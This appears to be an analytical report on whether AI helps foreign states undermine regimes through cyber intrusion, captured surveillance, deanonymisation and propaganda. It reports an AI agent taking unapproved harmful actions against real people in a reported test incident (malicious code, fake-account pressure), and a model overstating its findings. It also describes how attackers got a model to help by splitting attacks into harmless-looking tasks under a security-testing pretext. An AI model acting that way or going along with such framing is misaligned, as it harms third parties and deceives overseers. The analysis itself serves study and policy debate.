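That last reply defends the theory but makes it less reassuring for a regime. A foreign state that quietly copies a police database has disrupted nothing, so the trilemma doesn't fully apply to it. Maschmeyer also measured success by Ukraine's economy and foreign policy, and a government's hold over its own officials could weaken without changing either. His evidence on disruption is better than Healey's, because it comes from five real operations while Healey's examples are mostly hypothetical. But neither was writing about models that could carry out an intrusion themselves.

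### Speed

AI has made intrusions faster. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group built software that split each attack into small tasks, which looked harmless individually, and gave them to many copies of the model. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

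Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a typical sequence, it spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw and writing an attack, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. At its busiest, it carried out several operations a second. Yet Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work or secrets that turned out to be public, so the operators had to check all its results.

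Models have improved a great deal since then. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend.

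One of the two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April. AISI tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the simulation, which it did in three of ten attempts. A later version completed it in six of ten, and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial site, in three of ten.

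These networks were small and had nobody defending them, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of the newer model's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. Even so, AISI said the speed of progress had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

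The result also suggests that even a short lag could matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor, Astra, always succeeded. A government checking its own network with a model as good as Sol might therefore have missed a route that a foreign state with Astra would find every time. But this is only one network, and another might have been too easy or too hard for both models.

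Sandworm spent much of its 31 months learning how to operate power equipment. AI can read a manual faster than the hackers could, but somebody still has to obtain the manual, so it would be wrong to conclude that the 31 months have shrunk to five hours.

### Intensity

To hit many targets, attackers used to have to either hire more hackers or release a program that copied itself, as Sandworm did with NotPetya. Such a program attacks every victim the same way, which is one reason it is hard to control. With AI, attackers can instead run hundreds of separate intrusions at once, each tailored to its target.

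The risk of discovery still grows with the number of targets. Suppose that each machine's owner has an independent 2% chance of noticing the intruder in time. The chance that nobody notices is 82% with ten machines and 13% with a hundred. If AI makes the intruder stealthier and halves the risk per machine to 1%, the chance that nobody notices rises to 37% with a hundred machines, but falls back to 13% with two hundred. In this example, AI lets the intruder enter twice as many machines at the same overall risk, which loosens the limit on targets but doesn't remove it.

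Being discovered may also set intruders back less than it once did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group, with methods typical of Russian state espionage, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders used to publish the identifying signs of spies' tools, which forced the spies to build new ones, but this group could replace its tools automatically.

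The same group got into the technology authority of a North African government and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Such records help a government keep track of its people, so the theft is a good example of what a foreign state can obtain. Booz Allen mentions a similar case from August 2026, in which suspected Chinese hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

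There is less evidence on whether AI could cause severe effects, such as shutting down a country, than on whether it could copy files. Cooling Tower suggests that models can work their way towards industrial equipment, but it doesn't show whether the staff of a real plant could get the machinery running again within hours.

### Control

Of the three constraints, control is the one AI has eased least, and in some ways AI has made it worse. Attackers already had to worry about human hackers exceeding their orders, but an attacker that relies on AI agents has to worry about hundreds of agents doing so. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without anyone's approval. AISI's later investigation described how Anthropic's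 Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. A single agent that entered a hospital network by mistake could expose a secret operation, and the rival government might take the accident for the start of a war.

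AI could also improve control. Maschmeyer himself expected it to help attackers map networks, and a state could have its agents rehearse an attack on a copy of the target, which would expose mistakes like the one with the addresses. But nobody knows how the best models behave when they must stay hidden. When AISI tested Mythos Preview, it didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks. That list includes speed and scale, which is part of intensity, but not control.

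### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The owner of a system can use the same models to look for flaws, and can do so more easily than an intruder because it can read the source code and search the whole network without worrying about alarms. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model.

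By autumn 2026, software makers were issuing patches at a record rate. The NCSC's chief executive said in a speech that the largest companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

Even so, fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. A maintainer has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair and make sure that it breaks nothing else. Then every user has to install it. AI speeds up the writing, but a ministry may still delay installation to avoid restarting its servers on a working day.

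Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explains the imbalance with a saying among security researchers that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker can let an AI agent try anything and lose little if it fails, but a defender's agent with the same freedom might shut down the payroll system.

Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, by comparing the new version of the program with the old one. They can then attack users before they update. Anthropic describes criminals who do this, and AI makes the comparison faster. So when companies in the leading state fix thousands of flaws, they protect users who update promptly but may leave slower ones worse off.

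A lagging state is likely to have many users who are slow to install security updates. Sanctions may cut it off from official support, and owners of unlicensed software may get no updates at all. Its officials may distrust updates from a rival's companies, with some reason, because the NotPetya malware arrived in a software update. Software written for one country's police has few people to maintain it, and anyone who reports a flaw in it may fear arrest. These are reasons to expect slower patching, but they don't show how slow it is. They apply less to China, which has its own large security industry.

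The United States has restricted foreign access to American models, but the lagging state can still download a decent open-weight model to search its systems for flaws. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by six to ten months in 2025 and by less in early 2026. But attackers can download them too. The NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, many of them using cheap open models. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A regime that neglects basic repairs is therefore vulnerable to almost anyone, not only to the state with the best AI.

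On balance, AI seems to favour attackers for now, especially against owners who patch slowly. That could change, because a program has a limited number of flaws. An owner who fixes them faster than new code adds more will eventually leave attackers little to find, but most ministries are far from that point.

### Old, isolated and manual systems

Ukraine's engineers twice restored power because they could still run the grid by hand. Their equipment dated from Soviet times, and a modern plant without manual switches might have been without power for longer. Paper records can similarly protect a regime's control over its population from remote attack. Nobody can copy a police station's card index from another continent, though it is slow to use and takes up a lot of room.

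A computer with no outside connection is nearly as hard to reach. Stuxnet shows that an attacker can get malicious code into an isolated plant, usually through someone who carries it inside. The attacker has to recruit or deceive that person, which takes months and may fail, and better AI doesn't make it any faster to carry the code past the guards.

Age protects a system only if it is also isolated. M.E.Doc's update server was connected to the internet, and nobody had updated it since 2013. In 2017 Sandworm used it to reach M.E.Doc's customers across Ukraine. An old program on a connected machine is probably the easiest target, because its flaws are public and nobody is fixing them.

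Isolating its systems also makes them less useful to the regime. An officer at a checkpoint can't use a watch list stored on a disconnected machine, and software can't match faces against a database it can't reach. The AI that makes policing cheap works best when cameras, phone records and identity files are all linked. Each link gives an intruder another path, so a regime that automates its control becomes more exposed to intrusion.

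### What access buys

Spying is by far the best-established use of access to a rival's systems. State-linked groups have used AI to steal government records and officials' emails. A foreign state can also make direct use of some of what a regime gathers on its own people, as happened with the hacked cameras in Tehran. An intruder can keep spying for as long as nobody notices, and the stolen copies remain useful afterwards.

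States have caused brief disruption many times, but the well-documented cases, such as those in Ukraine, did not depend on AI. The Chinese and Russian-speaking groups that Anthropic caught were collecting information and left the systems running. AI should make disruption easier to cause and repeat. A blackout or payment outage of a few hours might matter at the right moment, such as when a government is trying to move troops against a crowd. Having access ready at that moment would take luck or an exceptionally well-informed planner.

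Lasting control would mean using part of the regime's own systems against it for months, for example by deciding whom the police database flags. No public case comes close to this. Anthropic found that the Chinese group probably passed its access to other teams for longer use, so an intruder can stay in a system for some time. But staying unnoticed is much easier than controlling what the system does, because each false entry gives officers a reason to be suspicious. An officer who sees that the database has cleared a man he knows is wanted can phone to ask why.

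## Can AI turn a regime's own surveillance into a foreign state's view of it?

An intruder who gets into a city's cameras or a phone company's records has far more material than people could review by hand, but AI can now review much of it. In February 2026, Israel used footage from Tehran's traffic cameras to help find and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Israel also had decades of ordinary spying to draw on, and published accounts differ on how much AI contributed.

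### More than anyone can watch

Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day. An agency would need 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts to watch all of it once, and most of them would see only traffic. Searching hacked footage for one person or car used to take teams of analysts weeks or months, according to *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026).

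Software now does most of this sorting, for phone calls as well as video. A speech model turns intercepted calls into text and a language model translates them, so an analyst who knows no Persian can search a million calls for a general's name. Programs reduce each face in a video to a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that some cameras calculate these lists themselves and send them with the picture. An intruder may therefore receive footage that the regime's own equipment has already analysed. Other cameras read number plates.

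Since about 2023, analysts have also been able to search video in plain language. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, according to a Financial Times article that ran in The Irish Times as *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026). With the new tools, an officer can type in a description, such as two men handing over a bag or a recently repainted car. Rotem Abeles, a co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, said AI had cut this kind of work from days to minutes within a year.

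Face matching alone produces many mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly identifies one passer-by in 10,000 as a general, and the cameras record a million faces a day. It will then report about a hundred false sightings of him a day. If the analyst counts only the sightings where the phone of the general's driver was also nearby, nearly all the false ones disappear. Linking records from different sources therefore helps more than slightly improving the face matcher.

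Linked records also show routines. Intelligence officers use the term "pattern of life" for a file on where a person usually is and when. If a bodyguard has parked in the same street at seven on 200 working mornings and then one day arrives at five, something may be happening that day. Software can make this comparison for thousands of people every morning and show an analyst only the exceptions.

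### How Israel found Khamenei

The Financial Times published the fullest account on 2 March 2026, two days after the strike, and The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026) reported it at length. The campaign began in 2001, when Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon told the head of the Mossad, the country's foreign spy agency, to make Iran his target.

By 2026, Israel had been hacking nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. It encrypted the images and sent them to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One camera near Pasteur Street, where Khamenei had his compound, showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms added to a file on each guard, which came to include his address, hours, route to work and the official he usually protected. That last item was probably the most useful, because a leader's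 guards have to be where he is even if he stays off the phone.

The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel also searched billions of pieces of data for unexpected centres of decision-making, using social network analysis, a mathematical method that treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. It can pick out a man with a modest title whom many powerful people contact. Israeli hackers also got into databases belonging to the police, the army and the intelligence wing of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the regime, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). The information they sought included where leaders would gather in an emergency.

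For much of the previous year, Israel had monitored the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers. It learned that a meeting planned for the evening of 28 February had moved to the morning. That day, the hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that officials were on their way. Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm that a target is present. The CIA could offer a human source, which was firmer evidence than camera footage.

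Israeli jets that had been in the air for hours then fired as many as 30 precision munitions. Israel had also disrupted parts of about a dozen mobile phone towers near the compound, so the guards' phones seemed busy to anyone who called to warn them. The strike killed Khamenei, the defence minister, the commander of the IRGC and at least a dozen other senior figures. Two more sources, one an intelligence official, confirmed the camera hack to Kang and Mednick of the Associated Press.

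### How much of it was AI

The Financial Times wrote in March of "complex algorithms", which Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran’s traffic cameras to track Khamenei* described as artificial intelligence and advanced algorithms. The difference matters because social network analysis, which also uses complex algorithms, is decades older than today's AI models. But an Israeli source did describe an AI-powered "target production machine" to CNN, in a report also published by the American television station ABC15. The machine takes in images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and produces a location as a 14-digit grid coordinate. Israel built it over the past decade, and a team of people checks its recommendations. Officials also told The Philadelphia Inquirer about a new, classified AI platform, which they ranked among the most consequential advances in espionage of the past ten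 years.

These officials spoke anonymously, and they have reasons to stress the software. Doing so makes Israel look formidable and draws attention away from its Iranian spies. Even in their own accounts, AI only sorted the footage and helped build the files on guards, while people recruited the informants and a person gave the final confirmation. ProPublica reports that in 2018, long before the new platform, agents trained by Israel broke into a Tehran warehouse and cut open its safes with plasma cutters.

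Khamenei also made himself an easier target by meeting his advisers above ground while American forces gathered nearby, even though he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs could not have reached. A month later, Israeli officials said they still couldn't explain why he did this. They also said their intelligence on these meetings had been good enough to consider a strike before the war of June 2025. If so, Israel did not need the AI of 2026 to find him.

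The best evidence that AI made a difference comes from Iran's own spying. During the June 2025 war, Iranian hackers got into Israeli road and parking cameras to follow prominent people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. They also accessed a camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit it. But people familiar with the hacks told the Financial Times that Iran could not process the constant stream of images, so the access was of limited use. One person can watch a camera pointed at a known building, but finding someone who moves around a city takes software that can watch thousands of cameras at once. Both states had access to the other's cameras, and Israel got much more from it because its analysis was better, though its informants and air force also account for part of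 the difference.

### Why the cameras expose the people who install them

Iran put up tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. Those in the subway use face recognition to catch women who don't wear the compulsory headscarf. Forbidden Stories' *Eyes of Iran* revealed from leaked company data that the regime had also secretly acquired FindFace, a powerful Russian face recognition program.

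Traffic cameras record a regime's officials along with everyone else. A minister's driver passes them as often as a student does, and probably at more regular hours. The regime could delete its officials from the face database, but the cameras would still record them, and anyone who stole the list of deleted faces would have a directory of officials.

In December 2025, the regime installed new cameras to monitor protesting crowds. An official in the region told the Financial Times that Israel hacked these cameras in real time and used them to learn who belonged to the Basij, a militia the regime uses for internal security. When the Basij set up checkpoints during the war in March, many members had stopped wearing their usual camouflage jackets, but Israel could still identify them from dashboard and traffic cameras, number plates, and drone footage of how people moved at the checkpoints.

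Iran's regime created the same problem with the internet. It forced the country's traffic through a few central hubs so that it could cut citizens off, but the messages of its own guards, advisers and relatives passed through those hubs too. A former Western intelligence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that an intruder hidden in the hubs would have a very strong vantage point. In 2025 Iran cracked down on the guards' use of phones. Israeli officials called the crackdown a temporary setback, because the guards looked at their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

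How much a foreign state learns from a regime's surveillance depends on how much the regime records, how much of that the foreign state can access, and how much of what it accesses it can examine. Suppose a regime records 100,000 hours of video a day and a foreign state can access half of it. If its staff can watch only one in a thousand of those hours, it examines 50. With software that can examine all of them, it covers 50,000, and if the regime then doubles its cameras and the foreign state can still access half the video, it covers 100,000. If it can't get into the cameras at all, it learns nothing from them, however good its software is. More surveillance therefore exposes the regime more only if it fails to keep intruders out.

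Other governments drew the same lesson from Tehran. After Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of a camera system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to disconnect it from the internet. In May, the head of Russia's security service, the FSB, told regional security chiefs that the killings in Iran were "a clear warning sign". China is buying cameras and software that can retrieve footage from a written prompt. These will help its police and any foreign intelligence service that gets into them.

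### The American wiretap systems

Having the best AI does not prevent this kind of exposure. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to build their networks so that the authorities can listen in when a court allows it. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into the equipment used for this wiretapping. An FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the group had first explored other parts of the network at two of the companies. The group had reached about 80 providers in the United States and abroad, including AT&T and Verizon, and had gained access to the communications of about 150 selected people.

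The FBI and CISA, America's civilian cyber-defence agency, jointly confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information that courts had allowed the police to collect. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that Chinese state hackers still had long-term access to networks on several continents.

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating odd activity in one of its own systems, which records the numbers that a monitored phone calls and the numbers that call it. The intruders, whom investigators suspect of links to China, probably saw the phone numbers of people under surveillance, according to Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reported that the system also held personal details of people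 under investigation. A foreign spy agency could learn from such a list which of its agents the FBI suspects, and therefore which ones it can still use.

Salt Typhoon's intrusions began before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work, and the FBI and CISA did not mention AI in their joint statement. But Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (December 2026) relayed a New York Times report that hackers linked to China had probably used AI to break into several American agencies.

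A state whose models lag by a few months can still read part of the leading state's surveillance. This does less to weaken its rival's control at home, because an American government does not depend on wiretaps to stay in office. Such access mainly makes it harder for the FBI to catch spies.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Surveillance also covers what people write under false names. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account took a good investigator some hours, so police forces and spy agencies did it only for important targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do it cheaply and in bulk.

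To test this on accounts whose owners were known, the researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model anonymized the accounts by removing names, links and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly declined to guess the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. At that price, a state could try 100,000 accounts for $100,000 to $400,000.

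In a second test, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised each person's posts into a short biography, and the system picked the 100 most similar accounts for each profile. Another model chose the most likely of these, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. When the researchers discarded enough low-scoring matches that 99% of the rest were right, the system still found 45% of the people. An older statistical method found 0.1%. A foreign recruiter with a stolen staff list or a police officer with a list of suspects would search in this direction.

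People who write more are easier to find. In a test on Reddit film discussions, with the system set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets of posts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These figures are probably too high for people who try to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. A cautious dissident would give away less than someone who links to his LinkedIn profile. Rare targets are also harder to identify reliably. Suppose 100 of 100,000 anonymous accounts belong to army officers, and a system recognises half of the officers but wrongly gives an officer's name to 1% of the other accounts. It produces 50 correct names and 999 false ones. An agency would have to accept only matches the system was much more confident in, and so would find fewer people. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one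 account in 10,000 had a match to find, their system could identify about 9% of those accounts while keeping 90% of its answers right.

A later study supports the main result. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix film ratings. In the test with the least information, the agents identified 79% of people, compared with 56% for an older matching method.

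An official who complains about his pay on a forum could become a target for recruitment. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could find important employees this way and build relationships with them online.

Dissidents probably have more to lose than the regime's officers. A government can forbid its officers to post anything, but people who want to organise a protest have to write to others. The regime can also compare their posts with phone registrations and other files it holds on everyone, which a foreign state would have to steal first. A regime that lags in AI could do this too, since Lermen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for the final check on Hacker News accounts, and the downloadable GLM-5.2 is about as capable.

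### Where this kind of intelligence fails

Pattern-of-life files work because people follow routines, but people abandon those routines when bombs start falling. Guards no longer drive to work at seven, and leaders move to bunkers. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, argues that cyber operations can therefore work for only a short time in a war. The more successful they are, the more drastically the victim is likely to react. Iran shut off the internet nationwide about four hours into the attack, though Uren doubts that foreign spying was the only reason, since the regime also does this during domestic protests.

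Four hours seems too short, though. By the end of March, Israel's military had counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed since the opening strike. Drones and informants may account for much of that, but Israel could clearly still find Iran's leaders.

Israel did make mistakes. It believed it had killed Ali Shamkhani, one of Khamenei's advisers, in June 2025, but he survived until the strike in February, according to Calcalist's *Hacked Tehran traffic cameras fed Israeli intelligence before strike on Khamenei*. In early March, Israel bombed the building of the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader, expecting dozens of members to be inside, but they were meeting online. An Israeli official said afterwards that the aim had been to stop the meeting.

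In Gaza, Israel and its allies spent a year looking for Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, and searched crowds for his long stride. Soldiers killed him in a chance encounter in October 2024. A drone had filmed him just before, but his goggles and a scarf over his ears prevented recognition. Hamas also relied on handwritten messages, which camera networks and phone companies don't record.

A regime that knows a foreign state is watching can also plant false information. A senior Iranian politician said publicly in September 2025 that Israel controlled all the cameras at Tehran's intersections. The regime could have responded by sending the guards' cars to an empty building every morning, though no published account suggests that it tried. Russia may be doing something similar with television. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin has heightened security and limited travel amid coup fears* (2026) describes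 a leaked European intelligence report, which alleges that Putin sometimes spends weeks in bunkers while friendly media broadcast earlier footage. Software learns a staged routine as easily as a real one, so an agency that relies on it still needs someone in the building to confirm whether the leader is there.

Loyalty is much harder to observe than location. A guard drives to work hundreds of times a year, which gives the software many examples to learn from. An officer may receive an order to fire on a crowd once in his career, and nothing in his earlier movements shows whether he will obey. A month after Khamenei's death, Israeli officials with access to this intelligence described the regime as battered but stable.

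## Can AI-made propaganda from abroad turn a population against its rulers?

A foreign state that can't tell which officers would disobey may decide to address the public instead. Governments have long done this with leaflets and radio. AI makes the material cheap to produce in any language, and a chatbot can argue with each reader separately. But to threaten a regime, propaganda from abroad has to reach people whose government filters what they see, and it has to change what they think. Then enough of them have to act at the same time, because police can easily deal with protesters who come out a few at a time.

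The best evidence on AI persuasion is about changing minds, and it comes from countries where reaching people is easy and acting on a political opinion is safe. The evidence from Iran covers reaching people, changing their minds and getting them to act, but it doesn't come from an experiment.

### The PRISONBREAK campaign

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) described a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. They called the network PRISONBREAK. Most of these researchers work at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital spying and manipulation.

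Darren Linvill of Clemson University found the first 37 accounts, which posted the same strings of hashtags at the same hours. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but 99.5% of their posts came after the start of 2025. About half had registered with the same uncommon email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, which suggests that the posters were more likely to be people at office computers than Iranians with phones.

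When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the network posted at least nine items that appeared to show unrest. Two days later, it told Iranians to empty their bank accounts and posted a video of a queue at a cash machine in which one person's body blurs and changes shape, a typical AI error. From 20 to 22 June, it urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight every evening, an established form of protest in Iran. It also posted videos that seemed to show neighbourhoods doing so. The operators had made some of these by cropping other people's recordings from days earlier, and others by adding the sound of chanting to unrelated pictures.

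On 23 June, from 11:17 to 12:18, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. At 11:52 one of the accounts reported an explosion, and at 12:05, during the strikes, another posted an AI-generated video of the prison entrance blowing up. The earliest genuine footage the researchers found appeared a minute later. International news outlets republished the AI-generated video before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36, the network told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, and said the area was safe.

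No crowd came in response to these calls. Hardly anyone saw most of them, though one got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. It came with a professionally edited video that mixed AI images with apparently real footage of guards abusing detainees. That afternoon, Iranian security forces took control of the area and moved the prisoners elsewhere. Fittarelli said in Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025) that the campaign "never had any traction in real life".

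The balcony videos did better, with 20,000 to 60,000 views each. But even if all 60,000 views came from different people inside Iran, that would be fewer than one Iranian in a thousand. The real audience was probably smaller, because the operators posted into large discussion groups, including one whose 17,600 members follow each other to gain followers, and may have paid for promotion. A fake music video, in which three well-known Iranian singers appeared to call for revolution, had 466 views on YouTube.

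Fittarelli and colleagues judged that the Israeli government or a contractor working closely with it was most likely responsible, that the United States was less likely, and that any other government was unlikely. Israel's foreign minister reposted the fake video, and the network promoted an openly pro-Israel account. The network's posting hours also matched a working day in Israel, but this is weak evidence because Iran is only half an hour ahead of Israel in summer and anyone posing as an Iranian would keep Iranian hours.

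The timing is better evidence, since it suggests that the operators knew about the strike in advance. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first bomb, and AI can generate a short clip in less time than that. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a professional team might have made it at short notice, but they think this is less likely. The Israeli embassy in Washington did not immediately answer questions, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers say Israeli government likely behind AI-generated disinfo campaign in Iran*.

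PRISONBREAK is therefore poor evidence about whether AI-made propaganda persuades Iranians, because so few of them saw it.

### Reaching people behind censorship

Iran has blocked X for years, so people there need a circumvention tool to read it. Someone who installs one has shown some willingness to defy the authorities, so a campaign on X mostly reaches Iranians who already disliked the regime.

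In February 2026, somebody used a much better channel, an Iranian prayer-time app called BadeSaba. As American and Israeli strikes hit Tehran on the morning of the 28th, the app sent its users a notification that began "Help has arrived!" More messages over the next half hour called on soldiers to lay down their weapons and promised them amnesty, according to the security researcher Olejnik (2026) in *Information warfare in Iran*. Gerut (2026) reported that the messages also called for a "People's Army".

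Gerut puts the app's downloads at more than five million, while Olejnik puts its installs at 37 million. Both figures include people who have since deleted the app or changed phones. But if the messages reached only a quarter of five million phones, about 1.25 million people received them, more than 20 times the views of PRISONBREAK's most popular balcony video. The messages also came through an app that religious Iranians had chosen to install, so the audience wasn't limited to people who get around censorship.

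Nobody has claimed responsibility for the hack. In Schneier on Security's *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, security expert Bruce Schneier says he thinks a government was most likely behind it. Olejnik thinks the intruders needed access to the app's servers weeks or months in advance. Hackers also got into several Iranian news sites that morning, and Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reported that somebody had taken over Iranian television stations.

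None of these accounts mentions AI, and people can write a few sentences in Persian without it. If a lead in AI helps a state send such messages, it is probably by making the break-in easier. The channel is hard to use twice, because the app's owners can shut the intruder out once they notice. Iran's government went further with its internet shutdown later that day. It isn't known whether any soldier deserted because of the messages, but the armed forces as a whole did not change sides.

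People also have to want what the foreign state is offering. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at universities in Beijing 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed China's filters. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. So Chen and Yang encouraged some of the students to read these sites, using newsletters and paid quizzes whose answers were in the foreign press. These students began to read foreign news and continued after the payments stopped. It seems they had ignored it earlier because they didn't know it was worth their time, rather than out of loyalty or fear.

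In poorer countries, low internet access may be a bigger obstacle than censorship. Only 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that this limits the direct reach of automated campaigns but doesn't make them harmless. Those online include journalists, civil servants, teachers and religious leaders, who pass on what they read to everyone else. Someone who then hears a rumour on the radio can't tell that it started with a fake account.

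### Changing minds

AI models can change political opinions in conversation, at least for a while. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk to 76,977 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved about nine points further towards the position the model argued for than people who had no such conversation. A conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

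Experiments on elections have found similar results. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the American experiment, of about 2,300 participants, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a small shift, but larger than the usual effect of a television advert. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate.

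By 2026, models were more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further. The models wrote nearly 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

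The models were more persuasive because they made more claims, with about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with 12 for the slowed-down version. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. But a propagandist can make that many claims only if the target stays for a long conversation. The methods used in Iran, such as notifications on locked phones and a video of a burning building, were too brief for that, so they lacked most of what makes AI persuasive.

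A lead in AI also seems to matter less for persuasion than for hacking. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, training a model with ten times the computing power made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. With its help, the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Giving the models personal information about their targets added less than half a point on average. On this evidence, a stolen population register would do little to make a foreign state's arguments more persuasive, and a government months behind the frontier could argue back about as well.

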